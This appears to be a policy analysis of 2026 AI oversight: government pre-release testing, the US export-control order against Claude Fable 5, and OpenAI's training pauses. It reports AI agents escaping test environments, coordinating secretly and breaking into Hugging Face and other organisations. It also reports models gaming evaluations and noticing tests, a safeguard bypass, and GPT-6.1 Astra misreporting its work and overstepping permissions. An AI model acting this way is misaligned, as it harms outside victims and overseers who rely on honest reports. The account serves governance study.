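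### Why a repair is easier to get than a delay

A company usually wants to fix a flaw that testers find, because the repair may take an engineer only a few days and a public break-in could drive customers away. Delaying a release is less attractive because it reduces revenue and may let a rival launch first. The evidence for a delay may also come from a simulation run with the model's filters off, and the company can always reply that its customers will use the model with the filters on.

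Apart from GPT-5.6 and the dispute over Claude Fable 5, in which CAISI reviewed the model's safeguards, there is no public account of a company changing a launch date because of what a government tester found. Anthropic presented its restriction of Mythos Preview as its own decision, and OpenAI went ahead with Astra. Companies may have quietly postponed other launches, but they would have had little reason to keep that secret while arguing that voluntary testing works.

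The institutes do not claim the power to stop a release. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, described their work in December 2025 as helping developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". The government added that the institute's report on AI trends was not meant to recommend policy. After the July incident, UK AISI wrote that it exists to uncover such behaviour so that people can deal with it before companies widely deploy more capable models.

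Some of the effects therefore appear outside the companies. When the Zero Energy results came out, the NCSC told British organisations to take outdated systems offline and repair known flaws within hours instead of days. TRT Haber reported that the prime minister had seen the results before publication. The day before they came out, he called for a clear line to keep AI under human control. None of this delayed GPT-6.2 Astra, but it could help the people an attacker might target with the model.

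### How much the tests can be trusted

Models increasingly notice that someone is testing them. Apollo found that at one high setting, Astra wrote about being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. Because of this awareness and its own short access to the model, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. In April UK AISI described an experiment in which it confined OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to a test environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

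In July the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber abilities. If a model gets the answer by a shortcut, its score overstates its skill at the task, although the shortcut may itself be worrying.

The July incident was partly the institute's fault. It had given models an open internet connection with their filters off, and people outside the institute had to deal with the consequences. It ran Zero Energy with the internet disconnected and in October described new security measures for its evaluations. Testing offline is safer but probably less realistic, since a real attacker would use the internet.

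The institute depends on the companies' goodwill for access to their unreleased models, which could discourage it from publishing results that embarrass them. It did publish the Astra result, and OpenAI still gave it a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is some evidence that an institute can be candid and keep its access. But OpenAI had already released Astra when the institute published the result, and a company might be less forgiving if the same report came out a week before a launch.

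## The US export-control order against Claude Fable 5

UK AISI and CAISI can only advise companies, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, gave Anthropic an export-control order three days after the public launch of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic took the model off the market within hours. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Commerce has not published its evidence for the order.

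### How the model went offline and came back

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. On Friday at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, with no exception for Anthropic's own foreign employees.

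In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign person access. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not say why the restriction was necessary. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and News Times published its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

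Anthropic shut down both models for everyone, although the letter did not forbid it to serve Americans. It did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed online. The NSA, which had been using the latest Mythos model, was among those affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

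Two weeks of meetings followed. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for about 100 listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale the next day.

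### What Amazon's researchers found

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The report is not public, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes it only in general terms, saying that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon had no obvious reason to exaggerate. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

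Anthropic confirmed that the method worked but disputed that it mattered, saying that the flaws were minor and already known, and that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also find them. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Administration officials described a much worse problem, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon".

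Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the flaws in the report were ordinary. It is weaker evidence about the method, because a prompt that gets ordinary help from a very capable model might, with some changes, get extraordinary help. Anthropic's answer depends on the safety margin in its filters, or classifiers, which it sets to block many requests that are probably harmless. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets into the margin may get help reading code and fixing its flaws, but the classifiers still block a request to build a chain of exploits. On this account, Amazon's researchers got into the margin but not past it.

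Some outsiders took Anthropic's side. A cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research told Fortune (2026) that it was not geared towards offensive purposes. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that more than 80 security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The signatories' view deserves some weight, but as network defenders they also had an interest in getting the model back, and most had presumably not read the report.

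The government's worry was reasonable in principle. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argued that if people could easily bypass the safeguards, Fable 5 might pose a national-security risk large enough to prompt government intervention in any other industry. Whether the safeguards were that easy to bypass is a technical question that nobody outside the two companies and the government has the information to answer.

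### The calls before the letter

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Sacks said that officials asked the company to fix the fault or pull the model, and that it refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that on the first call the company received no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that it never refused to fix anything.

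These accounts differ less than they seem to. An official in a hurry may mistake a company's request for evidence before a recall for a refusal. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence. That is little to go on when deciding whether to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people, as Anthropic described it.

The official who spoke to Axios gave another reason for the order, saying that the model had to remain locked down until the government had strengthened the defences of its own national-security systems, which could take a few weeks. A new filter on the model would not have addressed that concern. Executive Order 14409 had given agencies until 2 July to prioritise the defence of those systems, and Commerce lifted the controls two days before the deadline. The timing may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the government was using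 the order to gain time to secure its own systems, and the quality of Anthropic's safeguards mattered less than either side suggested in public.

### How using a model became an export

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rules also cover "deemed exports", so an order about exports could apply to users and employees inside the United States. For example, if an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology to a Brazilian colleague in the same office, the law can treat this as an export to Brazil.

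BIS usually controls technology through published rules that apply to every company. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

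Lawyers doubted that using Fable 5 counts as an export. A user abroad sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

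Commerce could reply that access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology, because a rival might put millions of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations expressly exclude that version from deemed exports. It is hard to see why laborious extraction should count for a model if it doesn't count for ordinary software.

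The letter's licence requirement was also much broader than section 744.22 seems to allow. That provision concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but Anthropic would have needed a licence even to serve a Canadian accountant. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but called the use of these provisions to impose a worldwide licence requirement "without precedent".

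Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and thought its authority at least plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks. A working attack program written by Fable 5 might therefore count as technology, and sending it to a foreign user might count as an export. This theory supports restricting dangerous answers much better than it supports banning all foreign use, which the government could justify only if Anthropic's filters were failing. The Harvard essay objects that the letter was about the models themselves and never mentioned particular answers.

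Legion, a litigation-technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing in part that the order exceeded Commerce's powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on the question. The legal theory remains untested and could be used in a later case.

### Questions from Congress

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked who had evaluated the model, whether the ability that worried officials existed in other models still on sale, and who would decide when Fable 5 could return. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology as subject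 to control.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing that there had been no interagency review of the order and that "is informed" letters do not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported on 17 July. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications, therefore did not have to approve an order that took a widely used product offline.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation" of the risks. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department, CAISI, was responsible for assessments.

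### Why Executive Order 14409 did not prevent it

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the letter. Section 3(c) of the order disclaims mandatory licensing, but it begins "Nothing in this section" and so covers only the voluntary testing scheme. Many people nevertheless took the order as a promise that the government would not license AI models.

Section 5(a)(i) preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". Commerce took its authority from the 2018 Act and the regulations under it, so if the letter would have been lawful before 2 June, it was still lawful on 12 June. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a company that felt misled by section 3(c) could not sue the government for breaching it.

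The executive order and the letter are harder to separate in practice. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this launch would be the order's first test case. If that is right, the first test of a voluntary scheme ended with a licence requirement backed by criminal penalties. Lutnick also described the government's role as a licensing authority would. When he withdrew the controls, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

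### The new filter and CAISI's verdict

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also catches more harmless requests, including routine coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending networks. The order therefore changed both the product and when customers could buy it.

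CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This assessment is public only through Anthropic, which has an incentive to repeat the favorable remarks.

CAISI's praise, if taken at face value, is more awkward for the government than for Anthropic. It covered the safeguards that were in place when Commerce issued the order, and Kessler said the department does its assessments at CAISI. The centre's researchers could consistently think that the safeguards were excellent overall and that Amazon had found a gap worth closing. But a company would normally repair such a gap while the product stays on sale, and the government has not explained why that was not enough.

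### The conditions for lifting the order

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane noted that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

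Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. It promised to give government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff assigned to help the testers. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, let the government see its threat reports before publication, and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic said it was already doing some of this work. The order may have secured the rest, but Anthropic had already submitted several models for testing and might have agreed to much of it anyway.

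The government kept some influence over access after the controls ended. On 30 June, when Anthropic no longer needed a licence, it wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to its other partners in the US and abroad.

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on at least the first measure. Officials might have scored it differently, but they and Anthropic could then have discussed that specific disagreement before any shutdown.

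### What pre-release testing had found

Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards. Anthropic reported that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any model already released, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. At launch, it said that narrower jailbreaks were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

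Amazon's discovery, at least as Anthropic describes it, was therefore the kind that everyone involved should have expected. The testing had given the government a fair picture of the model but had not produced an agreement on how serious a bypass would have to be before the company should delay the launch or recall the model. There is no public sign that officials objected to the release before 9 June. The administration says it had set expectations with Anthropic before the rollout and that the company then failed to take its requests seriously, but those expectations are not public.

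If officials thought that any route around the cyber filters was unacceptable, they could have said so in May, when Anthropic was still preparing the launch and a delay would not have disrupted anyone's work. By 12 June, the same decision meant cutting off customers in the middle of their work.

### How good a brake it was

Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it within hours. Testers and auditors cannot make a company withdraw a model it wants to sell, and a company's promise about its own conduct would not have done so here, because Anthropic judged that Fable 5 should stay on sale. Loveless sets out the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this view, export controls exist to govern technologies with both civilian and military uses, including frontier models. When officials fear that dangerous abilities are leaking abroad, the cautious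 course is to stop the leak first and argue about the technical merits afterwards.

The order did little to prevent a leak, which weakens that argument. Fable 5 had already been on public sale for three days. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who wanted the help described in Amazon's report could still get it from GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. The order also worked only because Fable 5 is a closed model.

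The order also placed a heavy burden on defenders. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the controls restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code". He exaggerated, since the order also kept out attackers, but it was defenders who lost a legitimate use. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach "volatile" and argued that it undercut global safety and governance.

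Some also suspected that the order was motivated by spite. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's label as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). But that ruling concerned a different department's decision, and Commerce reversed its own in less than three weeks, which it would have been less likely to do if it had been set on punishing Anthropic. Published criteria for such orders would have made the suspicion much easier to dismiss.

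The episode is strong evidence that the US government can take a closed frontier model off the market, at least until a court intervenes. It gives little reason to think the government would use this power on the right model, because officials could have sent the same letter whether they had correctly identified a grave danger or overreacted to a minor finding.

### Whether cooperation is still voluntary

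At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next frontier laboratory to come forward. Kessler came close to an open threat, answering that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. Spencer Fane's lawyers concluded that the voluntary framework was "coercive in practice", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that Congress might look at how the action against Anthropic affects other companies' compliance.

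OpenAI had agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. Large AI companies are especially vulnerable to government pressure when they are about to go public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observed that Anthropic had recently filed for a stock-market listing and that investors would worry about a government able to switch off its models at will. Such a company might comply even if its lawyers expected to win in court, because a lawsuit could take months and it would start losing sales the same evening.

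The threat encourages some kinds of cooperation more than others. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release and received the order anyway. Officials said the company's response to their phone calls was what angered them. A rival would learn that submitting a model for testing offers limited protection, and that it is wise to agree to White House requests. Companies may also become warier of reporting faults they find in a partner's model, now that one such report has led to a product being taken off the market for nearly three weeks. That would be bad for safety, and better rules for handling jailbreak reports could prevent it.

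In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a similar process in an essay days earlier, with outside risk assessments and protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also thought that Congress would have to set the standards if the government meant to allow or block frontier models. Kessler told the House committee that he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases, and pointed to the executive order for the time being.

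## OpenAI's pauses, the release of GPT-6 Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, delayed and restricted GPT-6 Astra, and cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. As far as is publicly known, no official ordered any of this. OpenAI made these decisions after its safety process failed to prevent its agents from breaking into another company's systems in July.

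### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models, running with reduced safeguards, escaped the test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

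Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, pieced together the events in between from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. During an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI learned that its agents were behind the attack.

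The victim detected the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI's investigation deserves some credit for leading the company to contact the victim, but by then the attack had been over for about a week.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to prevent the break-in. The behaviour behind it had emerged in the company's research environment in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and the company concluded that its alignment work had failed as much as its security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in the weeks before the break-in, OpenAI missed or did not act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI did not monitor every test and training run in which models used tools. It had concentrated on models its employees were using and on its largest runs of reinforcement learning (RL), the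 stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results.

### What METR's review added

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. METR measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research studies how to keep control of AI systems that may misbehave. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

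OpenAI had already disclosed that the agents worked together through a secret message board. METR found in its review that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scoring worked. If the agents were trying to do well on a test, the same thing could happen in other tests that have nothing to do with Hugging Face, which affects the choice of remedy.

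The review was seriously limited, however, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not May and June, when OpenAI could have acted on the warnings. Readers have only the company's own account of why it didn't. That account was fairly candid, since OpenAI volunteered the missed warnings, but an outside reviewer might have found more of them or blamed different decisions.

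### Who found the breaches at other companies

Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* In about half the incidents, the agents reached someone outside the company. The article puts the true number at over 80, but its writer co-founded a security company, Mitiga, and may have counted generously.

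Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests since April. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. Anthropic also reported that one of its models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that this went undetected for 72 days.

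Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. It is less clear who first noticed that breach or the incidents at Meta. In the British case from July, UK AISI was running the test and told OpenAI what had happened.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. It informed Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare portal, 84 days after the breach. Most of the victims apparently had not known, since an AI agent looks to a website's owner much like any other visitor or intruder. Hugging Face had staff who could spot and investigate an attack, but a benefits office or a small software firm may depend on the developer to check its own records and report truthfully what they show.

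### High, Critical and who decides

OpenAI first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) describes it as a 29-page document with a rating system for cyber risks. The two ratings relevant here are High and Critical.

Under the April 2025 edition, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also at that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and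 build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. Roughly, a High model could help a small gang attack hundreds of ordinary companies at once, while a Critical model could get into a system that a skilled team has spent years protecting.

A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The stricter 2025 edition required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI writes itself.

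Under the same edition, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he appoints then decides, and a committee of the board can overrule the decision. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company "may" review its determinations with the advisory group and that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The committee has real authority, but its members belong to the organisation that controls the company, and nobody outside OpenAI has a vote.

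### The August pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI barred frontier models in its research clusters from runs where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the other work case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reported a two-week pause in RL training on the latest models the company intended to release, including some training of Astra. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, while the largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August.

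On the night of 6 August, after a test result, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It told the public the next day, then paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. A significant number of those workloads were still paused on 18 August.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of Astra to every use in which the model had tools. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models use. This continuing use of computing power is stronger evidence that OpenAI is serious about safety than a temporary pause.

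The reasons for the pauses overlap. OpenAI needed to repair the environments from which its agents had escaped, and would have had to do so even if Astra had been mediocre at hacking. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But the RL pause began because of the incident, so the framework can be credited mainly with what OpenAI did after 6 August.

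### The designation and release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recent serious flaws in the same browser software. Astra did much better on the new version than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far less text, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

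Two days later OpenAI began the rollout. It gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue, its programme for network defenders. It warned other customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Outsiders can't measure the delay without knowing the original planned launch date. OpenAI had begun publicising Astra by early August, when it published the model's solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems, so a launch was probably near. It released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning, and in that time it tested the model further and strengthened its safeguards, so any delay most likely lasted only weeks.

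It is easier to verify that the restriction on cyber abilities acted as a brake. OpenAI linked the restriction directly to the Critical finding, and it kept a valuable feature from paying customers, who complained about blocked work. A company that had invented the danger for publicity would have had less reason to put up with those complaints.

### Whether the framework allowed the release

A model rated Critical can still be released if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and OpenAI judged that Astra's did. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. It still answered about one in twelve, which filters outside the model then had to catch. Whether that is sufficient is debatable, especially since UK AISI had told OpenAI that, in a simulation, Astra sometimes attacked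 outside targets without being asked to.

OpenAI's conduct is harder to reconcile with the rule about halting development, because the company continued some Astra work through August under tighter controls. If the 2025 wording was still in force, this work complied only if the controls counted as safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI may well have thought they did, but an outsider would want to see the standard before agreeing.

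OpenAI does not seem to have changed the framework's text before the release. On 18 August it wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework and that it "will evolve" the document. Two weeks later it assessed Astra against the same two conditions it had given on 7 August. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. There is therefore no sign that OpenAI loosened its rules to release Astra, but it did release its first Critical model before it finished writing the rules it thought such models needed.

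### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. The Wall Street Journal reported that the new version wrote better and could complete more demanding jobs without human help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*.

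Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, told the Journal that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up too easily. Suppose an agent asked to update a sales report finds that it has no access to the database. A lazy agent stops there, a good one asks for access, and an overeager one looks for another way into the database, completes the report and doesn't mention how it got the figures. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but, by Jain's account, had become too prone to overeager behaviour.

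GPT-6 Astra went on sale although it crossed the highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's framework. When OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave only the model's behaviour as the reason and did not cite any capability threshold. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview did not come from the thresholds in its policy either. People at each company looked at a particular model and decided that customers should not have it, and outsiders could not have predicted either decision from the published thresholds.

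### Safety or business

A model that misreports its own work is also a bad product. Customers would soon have noticed, and some would have switched to Anthropic. OpenAI therefore had both commercial and safety reasons for its decision, so this case gives little idea of what the company would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

The decision also cost OpenAI fairly little. It had just launched GPT-6 Astra, so it still had a new flagship to sell. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, it hoped to reuse the shelved model's base for later GPT-6 models, so it did not have to write off all the money it had spent. If its researchers already expected a better and cheaper version within two months, skipping one update may have been an easy choice.

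Cancelling the launch also had political advantages. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents, Florida's attorney general was suing OpenAI, and federal investigators were looking into the industry. OpenAI had recently joined Anthropic in calling for slower development, and the cancellation gave it a good response to anyone who doubted its sincerity. A spokesperson told the Journal that safe development starts with what companies like OpenAI do themselves.

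However, the timing was bad for business. OpenAI made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models. It competes closely with Anthropic for those developers, and it had to tell them that its latest model could not be trusted to stay within its limits. It would have been less embarrassing to say nothing and present a later version when it was ready.

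The evidence is good enough to say that OpenAI's own testing acted as a brake on GPT-6.1 Astra. The launch was days or weeks away when OpenAI shelved the model, citing a fault it had found in its tests. Reputation and politics may have made the decision easier, but nothing in the Journal's account suggests that OpenAI would have shelved the model if it had passed.

### What had happened by December

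GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale. On 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling it, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It is not clear how much of GPT-6.1 Astra is in its successor. Customers lost one version but got a better one some weeks later. On one test of professional work, the new version cost less than a third as much to run as GPT-6 Astra.

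GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol both rate Critical for cyber, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI sells Sol as an assistant for everyday work, at $10 per million output tokens compared with $40 for Astra. OpenAI's first Critical model, in early September, took weeks of extra preparation, and eleven weeks later the company was selling one as its cheaper option. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first of its public models to rate High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters, as its framework requires in some form, and released the models.

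The second training pause was over well before that. On 20 September a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. During the pause it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired, and training resumed on 1 October after 11 days. OpenAI announced the resumption only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported, so for three weeks outsiders could not have known about it or objected to it.

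The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they were doing. That wording does not rule out a route that took some effort to exploit. The day before, METR and Redwood had disclosed that they found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

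OpenAI said the September pause had nothing to do with the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. The pause could have delayed GPT-6.2 Astra by up to 11 days, or not at all if other work was holding up the launch. Its lasting effect was on how OpenAI trains its models. In November the company said it now considers training without live internet access the responsible approach.

### What a test before release misses

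The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only, so a test for deciding whether to release a model to customers would never have covered it. The White House's testing scheme has the same gap because it also tests models shortly before release.

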